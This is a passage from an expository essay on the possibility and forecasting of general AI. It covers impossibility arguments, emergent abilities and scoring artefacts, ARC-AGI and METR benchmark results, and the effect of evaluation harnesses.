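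Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn. People can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so perhaps the data contain functions as hard to learn as those in Perfect-vs-Chance. But people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. If the training data include these written steps, the algorithm may be much easier to learn. If the data leave them out, the task becomes artificial. For instance, nobody can predict a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key used only once, without seeing the key, and failing to do so doesn't show a lack of intelligence. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known ones, which a model could learn from published code.

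A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The No Free Lunch theorems show that no method is better than the rest across all possible problems, but some methods can be much better on a particular problem. Convolutional networks, for example, are well suited to photographs because they look for the same small patterns all over an image. A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would have to show that no method has assumptions suited to that task. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find a suitable method for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

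Gwern argues more generally that people who use computational complexity theorems to derive limits on AI often don't check whether the theorems' conditions apply.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach, though he does not claim to have proved the opposite. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, a more modest point that doesn't depend on their theorem.

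They also question whether AI can explain the mind. Radboud University reports a comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict tides long before they knew what caused them. This is a fair warning to psychologists who treat language models as theories of thought. But the tables worked, and a machine could likewise be generally intelligent even if it didn't help us understand intelligence.

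### The mind as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith reject the assumption that the mind is a computation. Rapaport (2023) sets out their argument and replies to it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they think it is mathematically impossible to predict complex systems well enough. They therefore put AGI in the same category as a perpetual-motion machine.

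As Landgrebe and Smith use the term, complex systems have two properties that make prediction hard. Their behaviour can depend on a long history, not just the last step or two, and averaging over time or over many cases loses information that matters. Conversation has both properties. Someone may refer to a remark made an hour ago, and an average of other people's conversations may be little help in understanding it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no distribution could supply adequate training data for language. They add that even an approximate model of a complex system is bound to fail, because its errors grow exponentially.

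This argument would rule out much more than van Rooij's theorem would. If it were sound, no computer program could have human-level intelligence, whether engineers trained it on data, wrote its rules by hand or copied it from a brain.

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They may have shown that nobody can model complex systems with the mathematics now available. To show that nobody ever could, they would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They cite that proof as an example of mathematical impossibility, but offer nothing comparable for the mind. In several places they refer only to "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model.

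Landgrebe and Smith say the necessary advance would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

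The demand for emulation is also questionable. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system (reproducing how it works in detail) from simulating it (getting the same results by any method). Human abilities vary, and an AGI would only need to fall somewhere within the human range, without reproducing any particular person's brain.

It wouldn't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport thinks a better test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. People also act on incomplete models of the world, because they couldn't take in every detail and would gain little if they did. A hot-air balloonist, for example, doesn't need to calculate the motion of each atom of gas.

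This also answers much of the worry about growing errors. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in a given town on a given day next year, but it can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated person might soon behave differently from the original and still behave like a person. Exponential errors are therefore a serious problem for reproducing someone's future behaviour exactly, perhaps through brain emulation, but not necessarily for building a machine with human abilities.

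A model can also use probability to handle what it can't predict exactly. The complexity theorist Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues that the data for machine learning often come from sources more complex than the models. The models handle this by learning distributions whose probabilities they can compute. Language models do this whenever they assign probabilities to possible next tokens.

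The success of language models since 2023 also counts against the claim that adequate training data for conversation can't exist. Rapaport had already noted that ChatGPT arguably gave appropriate responses in whole conversations, though he didn't think it understood them. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who say that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket might do it. But he doubts that statistical learning alone would succeed, and thinks it may have to be combined with explicit reasoning and programmed common sense. He is therefore defending the possibility of AGI, but not the view that scale is enough.

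## Whether new abilities can be foreseen

Language models have repeatedly gained abilities that nobody had predicted, even though developers can forecast their loss fairly well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The smaller models show no sign of such an ability, so extrapolating from their scores would not predict it.

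The evidence was a set of graphs with the same shape. As training computation increased, the score on a task stayed near chance, often across several powers of ten, and then rose steeply. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Some techniques followed the same pattern. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning started to help only at about 10^23 training operations.

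Experts can badly misjudge why a model lacks an ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without any such change, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training computation.

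New abilities depend on more than a model's size, however. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another large model had scored near chance, a smaller version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, perhaps because of better training data. Wei and colleagues also warned that some abilities might never appear and that others might stop improving after they appear.

### How scoring can create a jump

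Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
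|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily while the last one rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will most likely score zero on 100 questions and appear unable to do the task.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. Suppose three models of increasing size give the right option probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, and the most probable wrong option 50%, 40% and 30%. The usual scoring method gives a point only when the right option has the highest probability, so the models score 0, 0 and 1.

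Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of answers that were entirely correct jumped as the models got larger. But when the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model got some answers entirely right.

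They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. This matters more because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, not just those two. With almost 90,000 combinations of task, scoring method and model family by the paper's count, a few might also look emergent by chance.

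Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose. A small network that compressed photographs and rebuilt them got steadily more accurate as it grew. When they counted only the pictures rebuilt with an error below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the "mirage" existed only because of the choice of metric. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have real ones.

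### Why a smooth curve can still bring a surprise

People usually need the whole task done. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a nearly correct bank transfer can send the money to a stranger. If a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs. At 99.9%, it will finish 90%. Employers would notice a sudden change, even though the error rate per step had only fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

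Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters to a policymaker may itself be all-or-nothing, such as whether a model can write working malicious software.

The scoring argument offers some hope of advance warning, because someone who measured accuracy per token could calculate when whole answers would start to be correct. But they would have to know which task to measure and how its parts combine. Wei and colleagues had already tried something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the right answers was improving in small models whose scores were still near chance, but the researchers couldn't work out from this at what size the scores would rise.

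### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether the jumps would still appear under less strict scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then compared each model's pretraining loss with its results on 12 tests.

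Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. This helps explain why parameter counts had not reliably predicted when an ability would appear.

On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

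Du and colleagues rescored the two examinations using the probability that the models gave to the right option, which can rise gradually, but the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options 25%. The models were apparently becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding right ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same score to argue that jumps in the performance of LaMDA, another model family, were an illusion, so a smooth curve on this measure may be weaker evidence than it seems.

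The threshold may partly reflect models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. But the word problems, which have no options to choose from, showed the same threshold, and one of the eight steadily improving tests used multiple-choice questions in much the same format as MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder.

If an ability has a loss threshold and developers can forecast the loss, they can estimate when the ability will appear. But they can find the threshold only after some model has crossed it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

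### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a threshold using only models that hadn't reached it. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss, and therefore earlier, than one that has only seen a few examples in its prompt. The more examples it trains on, the earlier it starts to succeed.

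They described the score on a test with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A sets how fast the score then rises. If B is 25%, E is 2.2 and A is 100 percentage points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 2.3 scores 25% and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 45%. To allow for fine-tuning, they let E depend on the number of training examples, D:

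E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimated the constants k, α and C by fitting the formula to many fine-tuned models. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold, and many of the errors were much smaller. Still, an error of 0.1 can correspond to a large difference in model size. In another of their examples, a difference of 0.15 separates a model of 70 billion parameters from one of about 325 billion.

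They could forecast the threshold on MMLU and the word problems from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, but needed about half for tests of common sense and grammar. If the computation in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, that gives about a year of warning for the first group and six months for the second. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on some tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but smaller models had already begun to succeed at those tasks.

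Snell and colleagues also knew in advance that the four abilities would appear, because larger models already had them. They made one forecast without that advantage, for a difficult programming test on which all three of Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, since Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

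A bigger limitation is that the method needs hundreds of examples of the task. It can help developers predict an ability they already suspect, such as writing malicious software, but not one that nobody has thought of. It may also work less well for jobs that combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a limited set of examples often fails to improve a model's general abilities.

### Variation between training runs

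Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different abilities because of the seed, a number that determines the random starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of counting correct answers, so harsh scoring doesn't fully explain the split.

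An invented example shows how this could produce a jump. Suppose the chance that a training run learns a skill is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. The average success rate rises steadily with size. But a developer who trains one model of each size has an 81% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. In that case, the skill is equally likely to seem to appear between the small and medium sizes or between the medium and large ones.

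In the addition experiment, no model below a certain size learned the skill. Above that size, some runs succeeded with models much smaller than most runs needed. Models much smaller than the one in which researchers first see an ability could therefore be capable of learning it.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their final layers to random values 80 times, and retrained them each time on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller models split into two groups, while the larger ones all relearned the task. Much of the split came from whether a model learned to give its answer in the required form, which is a modest skill. It is unknown whether the largest language models vary this much.

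*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links the variation to attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. The study followed models with 14 to 410 million parameters, ten of each size, through training. Abilities appeared abruptly, and at unpredictable moments, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task required. If researchers knew which patterns an ability needed, they might be able to look for early signs of them, but the models studied are tiny compared with commercial ones.

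*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Both sides seem partly right on the evidence so far, since harsh scoring explains many, but not all, of the original jumps.

### Emergence in the science of complex systems

Physicists and biologists used the word "emergence" long before language models existed, and they mean something different by it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, explain that a property is emergent when a system becomes organised in a way that permits a new and simpler description, even if this happens gradually. In the standard example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following its molecules.

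They list five signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present:

- adding more components produces a new organisation;
- the system changes abruptly into a new state, as water does when it freezes;
- the system forms compressed representations and uses them;
- it finds a small set of building blocks that can describe a great deal;
- what it gains from one task helps with others.

A jump in a test score establishes none of these by itself. A program missing its last few lines fails, then works perfectly once someone adds them, but nobody would call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues think Othello-GPT's internal picture of the board is a better candidate, because it is a compressed model of the game. But they have doubts about this too, since another study described the supposed model as a large "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb.

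They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable, but it can't adapt its method for square roots to anything else. They think intelligence means doing more with less, by finding a few compact ideas and adapting them to new problems. Physicists, for example, apply the inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. In their view, language models have at best shown emergent capability.

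This definition is stricter than Wei's, and it bears more on whether anyone understands a model than on whether anyone foresaw what it would do. An ability could be emergent in the physicists' sense and still be entirely expected, while one that surprised everyone could be a large collection of memorised cases. The definition could still help with forecasting if researchers learned to recognise a reorganisation inside a network before the scores changed. Krakauer and colleagues say there is not yet a theory for predicting which tasks language models will master by getting larger and which would require a different internal structure.

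Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If so, many apparent surprises were the same surprise showing up in different tests. But in-context learning was itself unforeseen, and knowing that a model has it isn't enough to predict which tasks the model will be able to learn.

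### Could general intelligence appear before anyone measured it?

Developers can predict a model's average loss, and often its scores on tests where smaller models have begun to improve. They are much worse at predicting which new abilities a larger model will have, or when. Both can be true because an average over thousands of small abilities can rise smoothly even if each one appears abruptly. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training data may consist of many separate subtasks, which networks learn one by one. A network would then fail at a task that requires several subtasks until it had learned all of them.

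General intelligence requires many abilities, so it is unlikely to arrive as a complete surprise. Under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which averages ten broad abilities, a model would normally do well on most of them before it did well on all. Adding the last ability could still make a large difference. If a model lacked only the ability to keep learning, a method that supplied it might improve the model's performance in thousands of jobs at once.

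The forecasting studies also cover only pretrained models, while many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, tools and teams of agents. A forecast of pretraining loss doesn't account for any of these, and Snell and colleagues warn that their method may not work for models trained in other ways.

An ability can also exist for some time before anyone finds it. Wei and colleagues list step-by-step reasoning without worked examples as an ability of GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, a size OpenAI had reached by 2020, but researchers didn't publish the prompt that brings it out until 2022. A model could similarly prove more general than its tests suggested once somebody gave it better tools or a better way to use its memory. This seems more likely than a single training run that takes a model from obviously limited to generally intelligent, though nobody has a method that could rule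 out such a jump.

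## How general present systems are

A model may be more or less general than its tests suggest. A person who solves an unfamiliar puzzle can usually solve others, so an employer can use a short test to help predict how someone will do at work the test didn't cover. But a model may have trained on millions of similar puzzles, which would make its score a poor guide to how well it does anything else. The large gains since 2025 could therefore come from broader ability, or from training aimed at the kinds of task that people test.

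The ARC-AGI tests can help show the difference. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, designed the original test to be hard to prepare for.

### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

A task in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 by 30. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to delete every shape except the largest and give that shape the colour of the border. The rules rely on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, so schooling doesn't help much.

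ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that memorising was supposed to fail because every task is different, a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning, and the official test uses private tasks. This design worked for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, and pretraining larger language models helped little. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models. Even in March 2026, the newest pretrained models did poorly if they didn't also reason before answering, which is a problem for the view that scale alone is enough.

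ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules involve several steps, and people need about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% that May. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Some of this rise may come from practice. A model receives each grid as rows of digits. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. The prompt contained no reference to the test or the colours, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC-AGI in training. It could have learned this from the many public tasks, so this doesn't show that it had seen the private ones.

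A developer could get most of the benefit of seeing the private test's tasks without having access to them. A model can invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of tasks, little in the private test would be new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it.

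### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player has a few keys and can sometimes select a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize published 25 of the easier games and kept 110 private, with mostly different mechanics to make practice on the public games less useful.

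A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level it completes, the basic formula is:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of moves the model made, and h is the number a fairly efficient human tester needed on a first attempt. If the tester needed 10 moves, a model that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 50 scores 4%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched the tester on the first of five levels and then got stuck would score about 7% for that game. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall.

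ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a lower human score, though it used ARC Prize's own records of play. In any case, an ordinary person would score well below 100%.

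### The software around the model

A harness is the software around a model. Here, it passes each game to the model and returns the model's moves. Bigio and Sanders found that two features of ARC Prize's harness at the time made learning difficult. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

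They retained the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, a step OpenAI calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

By September, ARC Prize was testing models with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard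 harness at maximum effort.

The model was the same in both cases and the adapter contains no advice about the games, so the difference must come from what Astra retained between moves. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games while it still had its earlier reasoning, but it was worse at selecting which parts of that reasoning to write down.

Whether the higher score should count depends on the comparison. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapter's conditions are closer to theirs in this respect. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also succeed with the Standard harness. The Standard figures are also the right ones for comparing models from different companies. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

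Even the Standard figures aren't perfectly comparable over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* mentions a change to the standard prompt that invited models to carry information forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000. The new prompt might have raised the starting score of 0.5% a little, but it is unlikely to explain much of the rise to 62.7%.

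A harness can also contain human intelligence. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games and then built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness seems to have supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, a model that ARC Prize lists at 30.16%. The two figures may not be comparable, because outside developers can normally test only on the public games, which are easier.

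### The dispute over whether Astra is AGI

At Astra's launch, Brockman suggested that people would eventually date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize disagrees, although it calls Astra a major milestone. The games ARC Prize uses as tests have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Most jobs are different, since an employee may have to decide what the goal should be and can't replay a negotiation to see what another offer would have achieved. ARC Prize defines AGI to cover every skill a human can acquire, so these games test only a small part of it.

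Within that small part, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed about half as many moves per level as the typical tester, but it cost far more. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they solved it.

Astra might still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI has a test of professional tasks called GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no result on it for Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a newer version of GDPval. This improvement doesn't show that either model outperforms people at most work.

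In the same report's test of questions about real spreadsheets and documents, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts. An employer who needs the right figure every time would still have to check the rest, without knowing in advance which ones they were. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* cites Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who uses the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. The phrase describes these results well, but jaggedness is also a reason not to call the systems general.

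### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

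Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, H is the horizon and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do four-hour tasks reliably.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, a curve with a 20-hour horizon fits the results about as well as one with a 200-hour horizon.

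METR's time horizon also covers a narrower range of work than it might seem to. The tasks have clear instructions, are mostly scored automatically, and require no knowledge of a particular company or its customers. An employee doing 16 hours of work often relies on such knowledge, built up over months.

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the only problem that no AI had solved. By then Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors across the wider FrontierMath collection. The two scores therefore come from slightly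 different tests, but the corrections can't account for most of a rise of more than 90 points.

Using a computer remains harder for models than mathematics. Astra solved nearly all of the hardest mathematics test, but did less well on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model has to carry out tasks in ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks, taking about 40 minutes for each, a substantial improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

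Research is a more demanding test of generality because researchers must also decide which experiments would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result.

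The study covers only two papers, and the original authors may have judged the agents against their own approach. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, the study separates two abilities that most tests combine. The agents could write and run the experiments, but they did not produce research that specialists in the question would accept.

The ASI-Bench benchmark also varies how much help agents get. It has 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields and four levels of guidance, from the full method to only the objective and the data. The Swedish company Unizen AI, citing the benchmark's paper, reports that scores fell by an average of 24 points out of 100 when agents lost the guidance. The average score with the least help was about 27.

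Unizen built its own program with methods tuned to each task and no language model. By the company's own unofficial measurement, the program scored almost 80, well above every AI agent in the paper. Unizen was advertising its product, but the result also shows that a program can score high without being generally intelligent if people design its methods for 60 particular tasks.

### A profile of ten abilities

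A test of one kind of task can't show which abilities a model lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure these gaps by marking models out of 10 on each of the ten abilities in their definition of AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems, and only 4 for visual processing.

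Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn information from recent experience and keep it. GPT-5 scored only 4 for retrieving what it had learned, because it sometimes made facts up.

The researchers scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models would probably score higher on reasoning and perhaps on vision. It is less clear that they would score higher on storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide a model's weakness in this area by giving it a very large amount of text to work with at once. The Provider Adapter does something similar when it preserves Astra's reasoning during a game. This helps Astra finish the game but doesn't change its parameters, so Astra would start the next game having learned nothing lasting from the last one.

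The total also depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. Someone who thinks people need lasting memory to become competent at almost any job would give the zero for memory more weight.

### Broader ability or targeted practice?

Astra's high scores in games, mathematics and computer use could come from broad ability or from targeted practice, since a laboratory can train one model on all three.

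Astra's behaviour during the games is better evidence of general ability. In its notes, it invented a compact notation for a game's objects and the controls that moved them, and used it to plan several moves ahead. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For the maze game, it wrote one program to find routes and others for combat and the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. A model that had merely memorised solutions wouldn't need to do this. Astra may have learned this approach by practising on other games, but it applied it successfully to private ones.

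OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. This is weaker evidence, because the game is a sequel and people have written a great deal about the original.

Comparing results on the grid puzzles with results on the games gives more support to the practice explanation:

| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
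|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't identify the harness used for each score, though the figure for GPT-6 matches its result with the Provider Adapter. Differences in harness may therefore explain part of the gap between columns. They probably don't explain all of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games after OpenAI fixed the memory problems. A person who could solve nine in ten of the harder grid puzzles would presumably do better at the games. Some of these models apparently became good at grid puzzles without becoming equally good at learning in general.

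A model that has practised on enough different games may still become good at learning new ones, much as people do. How general it is depends on how far that skill extends beyond the tasks it trained on. ARC Prize argues that reasoning models can automate a field if pretraining covers it well and something can give exact feedback on the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field. The claim about humans seems overstated, because a good tax lawyer may reason badly about medicine, but the claim about machines fits the results so far. Models have solved nearly all the mathematics problems and games, which have definite right answers, and they do much worse at research where somebody has to judge whether the question was worth asking in that way.

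If models do well only on tasks close to those they were trained on, developers will have to extend them to one field after another, paying each time for new data and new ways of checking answers. General intelligence would then come from developers aiming for it, and fields without reliable checks would lag behind. If practice on checkable tasks also improves judgement elsewhere, some of the most important abilities could still arise as by-products.

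The best way to tell these apart is to test models on a new kind of task that developers haven't been able to prepare for. Test makers are moving in this direction. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models by their results on a collection of tests, gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming. But as ARC-AGI-2 showed, keeping the puzzles private isn't enough if their format is familiar. Ordinary people also have to be able to do the task without training, so that failure can't be put down to difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 came close to meeting these conditions at its launch, and every leading model scored below 1%, partly because the harness discarded their reasoning. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. The scores of Astra's successors on the first day of such a test, with their memory intact, will be more informative than their scores a year later.

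## What has been mapped of the brain, and attempts to emulate it

Engineers who have no theory of intelligence could try copying the human brain, much as someone might copy a radio part by part without knowing why it works. They would be aiming at general intelligence, so success would be an accident only in the sense that they might not understand what they had built. They would still need to know which parts of the brain matter and how each one behaves, and nobody yet knows this even for a worm's brain.

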